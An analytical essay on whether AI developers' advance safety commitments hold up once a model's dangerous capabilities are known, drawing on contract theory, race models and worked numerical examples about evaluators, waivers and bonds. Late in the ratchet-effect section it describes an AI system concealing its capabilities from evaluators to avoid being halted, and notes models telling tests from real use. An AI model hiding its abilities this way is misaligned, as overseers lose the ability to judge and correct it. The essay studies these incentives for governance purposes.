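# Do AI safety commitments agreed in advance survive once a model's capabilities are known?

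## Commitments made before and after a capability is shown

AI safety commitments are promises by companies that build advanced AI models. A company may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities, to add safeguards before releasing it, to let outsiders check the work or, in the extreme, to stop building. Most of these promises concern the most capable general-purpose models of their day, called frontier models, and a short list of severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research.

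A developer makes an advance commitment before anyone knows whether the model in question has the dangerous ability. It negotiates or announces a later commitment after tests or an incident have shown the ability. Advance commitments are easy to make because the developer does not yet know what they will require or whether they will ever apply, but they become harder to keep once the test results come in.

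### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages that often overlap. A developer collects and cleans data, then pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and feedback on its outputs, alternating this with tests until the results meet the specification. Engineers then combine the model with filters, tools and an interface to make a product. The developer can deploy the product to its own staff or release it to customers, and continues to monitor and update it afterwards.

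Developers typically make advance commitments before pre-training, sometimes years before, about models that nobody has designed yet. They make later commitments after testing the model during post-training, or after releasing it. By then they have paid for the training and have a model to sell.

However, a model's capabilities do not all become known on a single day. A model that fails a test of some dangerous skill may pass it with better prompting, further training or more tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release. Whether a commitment counts as made in advance also depends on which model is being considered. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, announced that the company had raised the safety and security standards it requires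 before training its next generation of models, and had moved the start of pre-training from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Those standards are an advance commitment for the untrained model, but Anthropic set them knowing what its existing models could do.

Developers run most of the tests themselves, but outside organisations, known as external evaluators, also test their models or review their safety practices. The best known are METR, a research non-profit, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published a statement on what the companies had redacted. The developer has to agree to the evaluators' terms of work, including what they may publish. An embedded evaluator places its own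 staff inside the company, with access like an employee's. According to Mathur, Amodei has called for laws that would make embedded evaluation mandatory.

### Thresholds, triggers and if-then commitments

Developers usually write their advance commitments into a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which severe risks they test for, what results would worry them and what they would then do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve such policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021.

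A threshold describes an ability, which nobody can observe directly, so a developer also needs a trigger. A trigger is an observable result, such as a test score or an official finding, that counts as reaching the threshold. Much of the later argument over whether a company kept its commitment is about how well the trigger matches the threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the early development of if-then commitments in 2023, gave the standard account of them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Such a commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place", and the developer agrees to delay release or development if the safeguard is not ready. In Karnofsky's example, the model can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, which might mean more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically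 damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The developer may deploy such a model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting this advice, and may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor store the model. Karnofsky thinks that, in practice, it would probably have to pause development as soon as warning signs appeared.

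Developers can't directly test whether the "if" has come true, because no one can responsibly have novices try to build the weapon with the model's help. Karnofsky lists substitutes. Researchers can give volunteers laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but this is slow and expensive. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model, then use the transcripts to learn which steps are hardest and build quicker tests. Or they can put written questions to the model, which is what developers mostly did when he wrote. Written questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may still be some way off. Developers can leave a buffer by setting the trigger low, so that safeguards apply once the model seems near the threshold.

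Much of the appeal of committing early is political. People who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same if-then commitment, because the second group expects to have to do little beyond testing. This is a good reason to seek commitments before anyone knows whether the capability will appear. It also means that some signatories agreed because they thought the condition would never be met, and little can be inferred from their agreement about what they will do if it is.

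Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he thought regulation would eventually have to back them. He also suggested that early commitments include an escape clause, which would let a developer stop complying if a rival outside the scheme were close to building more capable models. A developer that uses such a clause has not broken its promise, because the promise was always narrower than its headline suggested.

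### How the promises spread

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Six companies published outlines of their safety policies just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds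 at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Four more companies joined later. Publishing a framework was about the least demanding of the commitments, but in a December 2025 list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had not done so, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. Those that did publish have kept revising their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the latest in force since July 2026. As compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, five leading developers issued fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged these to have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds,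 independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

### Four ways to reopen a promise

In contract language, renegotiating a promise means that the party bound by it and the party that received it agree to change it. Some AI promises also have a second party. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of its Claude models. Those limits, which bound the Pentagon as a customer, exclude domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal activities, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Hegseth needed Anthropic's agreement to revise the terms, and he warned that the company could lose Pentagon contracts or be designated a "supply chain risk", according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. Threats like these weaken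 a company's right to refuse, but the customer still has to ask for its agreement.

On the Tuesday of that same week, Anthropic changed a promise of its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, the company no longer promised to halt work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. This was a unilateral revision, meaning that Anthropic could make it without anyone else's consent. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the policy rests on trust because Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

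Developers can likewise revise most safety frameworks on their own. The Seoul signatories announced their commitments through two governments, but neither government gained a right to object to changes. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories noted that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and undertook only to publish any changes and the reasons for them. All twelve developers in METR's comparison explain how they will update their frameworks, while nine state conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish, but they still write it themselves. When commentators say that a company "renegotiated" its safety policy, they therefore usually mean that it rewrote the policy. Renegotiation in the strict sense applies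 mainly to contracts with evaluators, governments and business partners.

A waiver also needs a second party, but only that party acts, by deciding not to insist on what it was promised. The wording of the commitment stays the same. At Bletchley, four developers agreed to give the UK's institute access to their models before release. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (Computer Weekly, 2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet done so by late April 2024. The delay alone was non-performance, which leaves the promise in force. If the institute had decided not to insist on access, that would have been a waiver. Outsiders can rarely tell the two apart, because waivers tend to happen in private.

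Reinterpretation of the trigger is even harder to see. The developer keeps the threshold and the safeguard but decides that a given result does not count. Developers can nearly always find a respectable argument for this, since a high score may reflect memorised answers from the training data and a low one may reflect testers who did not try hard enough. Vague thresholds make such reinterpretation easier. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as offering "important flexibility", whereas Magic and xAI rely heavily on benchmark scores, which are easier to check but may measure the wrong thing. Developers can also read a trigger strictly. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

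### What it means for a promise to hold up

A promise holds up if the developer keeps it when doing so harms its interests, such as by delaying a release, sending customers to a rival, taking engineers off products or revealing embarrassing findings. Under this test, a promise whose trigger never occurs has neither held up nor failed.

Many kept promises are weak evidence that a commitment would hold if keeping it required a sacrifice. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the specific goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards that would match all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished early, on 6 October. But meeting the goal did not require holding back a product, and Anthropic itself judged the result. The postponed training run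 is a better example of a developer making a sacrifice, since Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Yet he presented the postponement as a fresh decision that no incident had prompted. It shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up time for safety, but not whether an earlier promise could have made it do so.

Comparing advance commitments with later ones is harder than scoring either. A developer writing about unknown future models tends to write in general terms, while one that has a test result can name the model, the safeguard and the date. Advance commitments also differ just as much from one another in strength. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, Nvidia's response to its two lowest risk levels is to have engineering teams document the results, while OpenAI's response to its "Critical"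 level is to halt development until safeguards meet the required standard. If Nvidia always kept its promise and OpenAI broke its promise once, a count of broken promises would favour Nvidia because it had promised less.

A company that makes a promise after a dangerous capability has come to light knows roughly what keeping the promise will require, and can limit it to what the company is willing to do. It also makes the promise while regulators, customers and journalists are watching. Both facts should make later commitments look reliable even if timing itself has no effect. Advance commitments have been in force longer, so companies have had more chances to break them, and a raw count of broken promises would be biased against advance commitments.

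*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to predict what a company will do or to determine afterwards whether it complied. A company that adopted every peer's best practices would score 54 percent on the assessment's scale, three times the current median. There are no standardised external audits. Bengio and colleagues cite only limited outside checks on compliance and one study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary pledges.

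The ideal study would compare a safeguard promised before a model was tested with the same safeguard promised after testing, for the same developer and model. No study has made this comparison. The available evidence is indirect and comes from economic theory, laboratory games, the revision history of the frameworks, a few episodes in which a model came close to a threshold, and contracts from industries that have made conditional promises for much longer than AI developers have.

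## Why agreed safeguards are reopened once a capability is known

Economists have long studied why people abandon plans that were sensible when they made them. A party that can change its promise alone may later find that keeping it is no longer in its interest. Two parties to a contract may both prefer to change it, even though either could enforce it. The theory was developed for monetary policy, employment contracts and the regulation of utilities, so it can show which incentives to look for in AI development but not how strongly they affect a particular company.

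### Time inconsistency

In the classic account, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott showed that a government which always picks the best policy for the current situation can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule, even if its goals never change and it knows exactly what its actions will do. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best at the outset is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out. Many policy decisions have this problem, according to the background paper for their shared 2004 Nobel Prize.

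One of their examples concerns houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, but once houses exist, the government ought to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government could announce that it will never build these defences, and if people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But people can work out that the government will protect a town once it is there, so they build their houses, and army engineers then build the dams and levees.

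Patents are a closer parallel to safety commitments. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage research. Once an invention exists, the monopoly only keeps prices high, so the efficient policy is to refuse the patent. Few people would recommend this, because inventors would stop trusting the promise and have less reason to do research.

In the formal version, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂ in two periods, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. People make their first decision partly on the basis of the policy they expect later, so x₁ depends on π₂. A government that chooses π₂ in the second period takes x₁ as given, and picks the policy at which

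∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan from the point of view of the first period has another term on the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The two conditions agree only if the extra term, which is the effect of the expected later policy on earlier behaviour, is zero. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government in their model considers the whole future. It goes wrong because nothing makes it count an effect that is already in the past.

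Safety commitments also have much of their effect before a dangerous capability appears. A government may put off legislation, a customer may sign a contract and a researcher may take a job because they expect a developer to keep its promise. Once the capability appears, a developer that looks only at future consequences will ignore these decisions because they have already been made. Kydland and Prescott's government abandons its plan even though it wants only what is best for society, and a developer has the added pressure of profit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a company that sincerely wants to be safe cannot credibly promise to maintain its standards without outside enforcement, because its shareholders may press it to cut corners.

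### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer is about to train a model that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The developer can promise that, if the model is dangerous, it will delay the release until safeguards are ready. The delay would cost it $100 million. Signing the promise brings in $30 million immediately, perhaps because a large customer places an order.

When the developer signs, the promise has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so signing earns it 10 on average and it can sign in good faith. Suppose tests then show that the model is dangerous. The developer keeps the 30 whatever it does next, while delay would cost the full 100. If nothing else is at stake, it will release the model, even though it did not lie when it signed and its values have not changed.

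A customer who foresaw this would not have paid the 30 for the promise, and the developer would have earned nothing from signing. A binding promise would have earned it 10. So a developer can have a selfish reason to want its own promises enforced, at least until the test results arrive.

Suppose the developer makes the promise in a contract with an external evaluator, and owes the evaluator 150 if it releases a dangerous model without safeguards. Breach now costs 150 and delay costs 100, so the developer prefers to delay. But the evaluator can waive the requirement. Suppose also that an unsafeguarded release causes harm of 300, of which the evaluator bears 10 and everyone else bears 290. A waiver saves the developer 100 and costs the evaluator 10, so together they gain 90. Both are better off if the developer pays the evaluator between 10 and 100 for the waiver. The table shows the outcome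 if they agree on 55, leaving out the 30, which the developer keeps in either case.

| | Developer delays release | Evaluator waives for 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | −100 | −55 |
| Evaluator | 0 | +45 |
| Everyone else | 0 | −290 |
| Total | −100 | −300 |

A larger penalty for breach would not prevent a waiver. If the developer owed 1,500, it would be even less willing to breach, but a waiver would still save it 100 and cost the evaluator 10. The waiver would fail if the evaluator stood to lose more than 100, or if the people who bear the other 290 also had to consent. A contract between two parties is therefore weak protection when most of the harm would fall on others.

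This conclusion assumes that the evaluator counts only its own losses. Many people work for evaluators because they care about public safety, and an evaluator that gave full weight to the harm of 300 would reject any offer the developer could sensibly make. The public is then relying on the evaluator's motives, because the contract lets the evaluator refuse a waiver but doesn't require it to.

### Contracts that both sides want to change

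The parties could try to avoid later bargaining by writing down what should happen in every case. Moore and Hart (1988) explain in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* that this is often not feasible, because people may be unable to describe future situations in enough detail for a court to verify which one has occurred. Their contract is then incomplete, and adding other provisions can only partly make up for this.

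This problem is especially severe in AI contracts because the parties may be describing a model that does not exist yet. Specialists on both sides might agree that a model gives "meaningful help" to a novice who wants to make a weapon, yet be unable to prove it to a judge. A benchmark score would be easier to prove but can be a poor guide to the danger. Even perfect wording would not stop the two parties from cancelling the contract if both wanted to, although drafters can make this harder, for instance by requiring a third party's consent.

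The prospect of renegotiation can do damage before anyone renegotiates. Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, studied an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries. The two sign a contract, the worker chooses how hard to work, and they can then agree on new terms before either of them sees the results. The original contract encourages effort by paying more for good results, but this makes the worker's pay depend partly on luck, which a cautious worker dislikes.

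Once the worker has made the effort, the risk in performance pay no longer serves any purpose. The worker would accept a lower but certain payment, and the employer would save money by offering it. But a worker who expects this deal knows that pay will not depend on results, and so has no reason to try hard. Fudenberg and Tirole found that the employer therefore cannot get high effort with certainty. In equilibrium, the worker sometimes tries hard and sometimes does not. Performance pay survives because the employer does not know which has happened, and an employer who suspects slacking is less willing to offer a safe salary instead.

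Renegotiation is a particular danger when the consequences of an action take a long time to appear. The working-paper version, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), gives the example of a defence contractor whose equipment takes years to prove durable, which leaves plenty of time to renegotiate the warranty. Similarly, an AI developer might promise to compensate a government customer if a model causes a serious accident. After training the model, the developer offers a discount in return for a cap on its liability, and the customer accepts. If the developer expected this from the start, it had less reason to take care during training, and the customer could not undo that by refusing the discount.

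However, the result depends on who proposes the new terms. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* (Wickelgren, 2003) contrasts Fudenberg and Tirole's finding, where the employer makes the offer, with later work by Ma and by Matthews, where the worker makes it and the original contract survives. One plausible reason is that a worker who asks to bear less risk appears not to have worked hard. Similarly, a developer that asked for a liability cap shortly before a launch would give its customer reason to wonder what it had found. Renegotiation therefore harms safety most when the party meant to enforce the terms offers to relax them.

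### What an unpaid evaluator has to lose

An evaluator that takes no payment from a developer has no fee to lose, and would presumably refuse an offer of 55 for a waiver. But it still needs access to the developer's future models, and developers decide how much access to give, and when. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), external evaluators had just one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can try basic prompts and look for obvious vulnerabilities. With more time, they can design their tests properly, adapt them to the model and fix errors in them.

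Future access can therefore replace money in the worked example. The developer might let the evaluator start earlier on the next model, which would cost the developer far less than a delayed release. If the evaluator values this at more than the 10 it would lose from a waiver, both sides gain. The evaluator may agree to a waiver even without an offer, simply because it suspects that insisting on its rights now would get it worse terms next time.

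The evaluator may also give way for the public's benefit. If it loses access, nobody may be there to catch a more dangerous model next year. This is a serious argument, but it will apply equally next year, so an evaluator that always accepts it will never insist on the agreed safeguards.

A developer may also keep to the agreement to protect its future dealings. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as a valuable asset that people can put up as collateral for their good behaviour. A developer that ignored its evaluator might lose the trust of customers and governments. If it expected this to cost more than 100, it would delay the release even without a contractual penalty. But the evaluator probably has more to lose from a dispute, because only a few companies build frontier models, while a developer can usually find another evaluator. Some dangerous skills, such as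 finding flaws in software, are also commercially valuable, so a more capable model may raise the cost of delay from 100 to 500. The risk of losing a reputation worth 200 would then no longer be enough to stop the developer from releasing the model.

### The case for early terms

A developer expects to lose less by agreeing to safeguards before a model is tested. In the worked example, the promise has an expected cost of 20 before the tests, so 30 is enough to buy it. After the tests, the same promise costs 100. The people who would be harmed could in principle pay the developer to wait and still be better off, but millions of people cannot easily organise such a payment. It would also reward developers for building dangerous models.

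Agreeing on safeguards early also helps because nobody knows yet who will be ahead. A developer that might end up leading or trailing has reason to accept rules it could live with in either position. Once the order is clear, the leader and its rivals are likely to want different rules. For instance, *Silent Revision* (2026) records that Anthropic's revised promise to delay dangerous models lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Whether the promise applies now depends on the company's place in the race, which nobody could know in advance.

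*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking less care. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Teams also have different aims, and the level of enmity e represents how bad a team considers a rival's success. When e = 1, a team considers it as bad as a disaster.

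In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), capped at 1. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, s is 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

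With the same values, the risk rises to 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, and stays there if every team's capability is known to all. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. If capability matters twice as much (μ = 2), the risk is zero when teams know no one's capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when all know everyone's. Risk is always lowest in this model when teams know nothing about capability. However, the teams never make agreements, so the model supports early commitments only indirectly. It shows that knowing who is ahead can make developers less careful, and therefore that developers give up less by making a promise before they know.

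The finding also depends on how decisive capability is. In *Information in risky technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager object that the most capable team does not always win a real race, and they add a measure of capability's decisiveness to the model. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners gains a team so little that the race is safe whatever the teams know. As capability becomes more decisive, the race is at first most dangerous when teams know only their own capabilities, partly because some wrongly believe they are behind. Public knowledge becomes the most dangerous case only when capability is highly decisive. Emery-Xu and coauthors conclude that revealing capabilities is otherwise better than keeping them private, and they warn against relying too much on any single model, including theirs.

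Early agreement could also reduce what a developer loses by delaying a model, much of which may be customers who go to rivals. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* illustrates this kind of problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. If one player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other prefers to cooperate too. An unconditional promise to cooperate would not have this effect. The equivalent for AI developers would be a promise to delay a dangerous model if competitors did the same. Companies should be more willing to make such promises while each can still imagine needing the others to hold back.

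### The ratchet effect

Another argument for setting terms early concerns what developers reveal. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator that pays a firm to carry out the same project in each of two periods. The firm's cost is β − e, where β measures its underlying inefficiency and e is its effort to save money. The firm knows β, but the regulator sees only the total cost. After the first period, the regulator uses this cost to estimate β, then sets the terms for the second.

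A firm that reveals its true efficiency in the first period will face terms in the second that leave it no profit. If it instead imitates a very slightly less efficient firm, it gives up almost nothing in the first period, because its choice there is still close to its best one, and it earns a profit in the second because the regulator underestimates it. Every efficient firm has this incentive, and Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period payment scheme can get all firms to reveal their true efficiency. This is the ratchet effect, in which good performance today brings harder demands tomorrow. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid part of their output to avoid looking too productive.

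A developer that expects others to set safeguards after it reports its test results has a similar reason to make its model look less dangerous. It could test half-heartedly, or stop testing when the results start to look worrying. Laffont and Tirole's regulator can remove the problem by fixing the terms for both periods at the start. Its best scheme is to offer the same terms in both periods and ignore what it learns in between.

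But this remedy only partly carries over to AI safety. An if-then commitment has to depend on test results, because a dangerous result is supposed to trigger safeguards. The developer therefore still has a reason to hide such a result. Fixing the terms early helps by removing the fear that someone will tighten them further after an honest report, but much of the incentive to hide the result remains.

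*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) shows how large that incentive can be. It considers an AI system that humans will halt if they find it too capable. If V is the value to the system of continuing and η is the chance that evaluators detect concealment, every highly capable system hides its ability when it gives up less than (1 − η)V by doing so. The paper is about AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to a company that would lose 100 from delay. If outside testers caught half of all concealment, the company would be willing to spend up to 50 on hiding the danger. Better testing reduces this figure whether the parties agree the terms before or after the capability is known. The paper also argues that a commitment device is most likely to work if humans set it up while they still have leverage over the AI. By analogy, governments may find it easier to bind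 developers before coming to depend on them.

Developers also have reasons to display their models' capabilities. Laffont and Tirole contrast their model with one by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which people try to look as able as possible because a competitive market rewards past performance. AI companies face both sets of incentives, since they want investors to see powerful models and regulators to see safe ones. When a dangerous skill also has commercial value, as hacking does to security firms, developers may choose to advertise it. They seem more likely to conceal skills with few legitimate buyers, such as helping novices make biological weapons.

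### The case against early terms

People who set terms early have to choose a trigger for a model they have never seen, and they may choose one that harmless models set off. Let q be the probability that a model that sets off the trigger is dangerous. In the worked example, delay prevents an expected harm of 300q and causes a loss of 100, so it is worthwhile only if q is greater than one third.

Even a fairly good test can fall short of this. Suppose, as before, that 20 percent of models are dangerous, and that the test catches 90 percent of these but also flags 40 percent of harmless models. Out of every 100 models, it flags 18 dangerous ones and 32 harmless ones, so q is 0.36 and delay is barely worthwhile. If it flags half of the harmless models instead, q falls to 0.31 and delay does more harm than good. A developer that sets its trigger low to leave a margin of safety makes these false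 alarms more common.

There are good reasons to reopen some promises. If further tests show that q is only 0.1, delay costs 100 to prevent an expected harm of 30, and society does better if the developer releases the model. A rule against all reopening would force the delay anyway. But a developer with a dangerous model can also claim that the trigger was a false alarm. The developer bears the whole cost of delay and little of the harm, so it would like to release the model even when q is high, which makes it a poor judge of q. A commitment that someone independent can revise is better than one that nobody can revise, and both are better than one that the developer can revise alone.

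The other reason to wait is that a demonstration can strengthen the side asking for safeguards. Before the tests, releasing the model without safeguards has an expected harm of 0.2 × 300 = 60. Delay costs 100, so a government choosing between the two would allow the release. If the tests show that the model is dangerous, the expected harm rises to 300 and the government should order the delay. An if-then commitment would in theory produce the same result without waiting, but people who think a danger is unlikely have little reason to work on making the commitment enforceable until they see a demonstration.

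The test result therefore raises both what the developer loses by keeping its promise, from an expected 20 to a certain 100, and the harm that safeguards would prevent, from an expected 60 to 300. Which increase affects the outcome more depends on whether the people at risk can act on what they have learned. If a regulator or a major customer can block the release on their behalf, they may obtain stricter terms than the developer would have signed in advance. The safeguards are more likely to be waived if the people at risk have only an evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill.

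## Contract terms that make reopening harder

In the worked example, an evaluator that would bear only 10 of a total harm of 300 could profit by selling its consent to an unsafeguarded release. Drafters can change this by requiring someone else's consent, increasing each side's loss if it gives way, or deciding in advance what happens during a dispute. Economists developed most of these remedies for trade between firms, so the case for applying them to AI developers rests on reasoning rather than evidence.

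### Who has to consent

Suppose the right to waive the safeguards belongs to a body that represents everyone at risk and counts the full harm of 300. A waiver saves the developer only 100, so the developer wouldn't pay enough to get one. The body could still agree to sensible changes, for instance if further tests lowered the expected harm to 30, because any payment between 30 and 100 would then leave both sides better off. The original evaluator would have sold its consent whether the expected harm was 300 or 30.

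This only works if the payment goes to the people at risk. If the body keeps the money for its own budget, it has much the same incentives as the evaluator. The body also has to represent most of those people. A national regulator whose citizens bear a quarter of the harm would count only 75 in harm and might accept a payment of 80, leaving foreigners to bear the rest. Drafters could require several countries to consent, but each could hold out for a larger share, which might block sensible changes too.

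The body would also need enough expertise and access to judge how dangerous the model is, and enough independence to say so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for auditors that would also suit a body that holds waiver rights. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from industry, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. These rules remove some reasons to favour the developer, but whether the body puts the public first depends more on who appoints it and who can dismiss it.

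### Third parties and collusion

Contracts often deter cheating by threatening an outcome that is bad for both sides. *Implementation and Renegotiation* (Maskin and Moore, 1999) explains why such threats can fail. If the bad outcome arrives, both parties would rather renegotiate and agree on something better, so a party that expects this has little to fear from cheating.

Their main example is a seller who can make a costly improvement to a product. Both sides know whether she has made it, but neither can prove it in court. In an AI version with invented numbers, a developer can spend 60 on safeguards that raise a model's value to a government customer from 20 to 100. The contract sets a price of 99 and lets the customer refuse the model, which is meant to happen only if the safeguards are missing. But the customer can refuse a model that has the safeguards and bargain over a new price. If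 the two sides split the gains equally, the new price is 50 with safeguards and 10 without. The safeguards therefore earn the developer 40 and cost it 60, so it does not build them.

Maskin and Moore show that no two-party contract can solve this problem if the parties split the gains equally and care only about average payoffs. The developer can never recover more than half of the value it creates. But adding a third party solves the problem, even if the third party knows nothing about the product. The developer first declares whether it has built the safeguards. If it says no, the price is 20. If it says yes, the customer must either pay 100 or challenge the claim. A challenge costs the customer 70, which goes to the third party, and the developer and customer then bargain over the model as before.

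If the developer has built the safeguards, the customer breaks even by paying 100 but ends up with 50 − 70 = −20 by challenging, so it pays. If the developer is lying about having built them, the model is worth only 20, so the customer loses 80 by paying 100 and 60 by challenging. It challenges, and the developer gets 10 instead of the 20 it would have received for telling the truth. The developer does best by building the safeguards and saying so, which earns it 100 − 60 = 40.

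The two sides can't agree to cancel the payment of 70, because it goes to a third party. But the third party might collude with one of them. If it secretly promised to refund 60 of the 70 to the customer, the customer could challenge a good model and gain 40, and the third party would keep 10. Maskin and Moore acknowledge that collusion is possible and that economists disagree about whether a contract can rule it out. A public treasury is probably harder to bribe than a private company set up to receive such payments. The scheme also depends on the customer knowing whether the safeguards are good, which would require much more access than most customers have.

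### Bonds and hostages

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) discusses how hostages can support trade. A hostage here is something valuable that a party hands over and loses if it breaks its word. For a developer, the simplest kind is a bond. Before training the model, the developer could place 150 in escrow with a neutral holder. It would get the money back if the tests found no danger, or if it delayed a dangerous model until safeguards were ready. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would save it 100 but forfeit the 150. Nobody would have to sue for the money, which matters if the developer might be bankrupt by then.

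Bonds are expensive because they tie up money the developer could invest in its business. At a return of 10 percent a year, locking away the 150 for two years costs the developer about 30, which is everything it earned by signing. A bond can also become too small to prevent release. If the cost of delay rises to 500, the developer will give up the 150 and release the model.

If a forfeited bond goes to the evaluator, the evaluator could agree to give up the 150 in return for a smaller payment, just as it could sell a waiver. A fund for the people at risk would be a better recipient, provided the bond can't go back to the developer without the fund's consent. But whoever receives the money has a reason to find breaches, so someone else should decide whether one has occurred. Williamson describes credible commitments as reciprocal, and the evaluator could also post a smaller bond, which it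 would lose if an independent review found that it had raised the alarm without good grounds.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of this research, also considers what hostages signal about whoever offers them. A developer that volunteers a large bond may be signalling that it intends to keep its promise. But a developer that thinks dangerous capabilities will never appear would also be willing to post the bond, since it expects to get the money back. The signal is therefore least informative about the sceptics who found it easy to sign an early if-then commitment.

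### Paying for compliance

Instead of paying 30 on signing, the customer could promise to pay 150 if the developer delays a dangerous model. Since the model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, this still costs the customer 30 on average, and the developer still expects to earn 0.2 × (150 − 100) = 10. But if the model is dangerous, the developer now gains 50 by delaying it.

However, the developer then earns 50 from a dangerous model and nothing from a safe one, so it would want its model to set off the trigger, even by mistake. The customer could remove this incentive by paying the same amount for a safe model as for a properly delayed one, but it would then have to pay more than 100 every time, instead of 150 one time in five.

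The customer may also regret its promise. Once the tests show that the model is dangerous, the customer owes the developer 150 for delaying the release, but it could offer 60 to release the model instead. The developer would prefer 60 to 50, and the customer would save 90. The customer will make this offer unless it expects to lose more than 90 from the release. Putting the 150 in escrow ensures the money is there, but it won't prevent this deal unless a third party must approve it. Paying on compliance is therefore a good remedy when only the developer wants to break its promise, but not when both parties want to change it.

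### Rules for renegotiating

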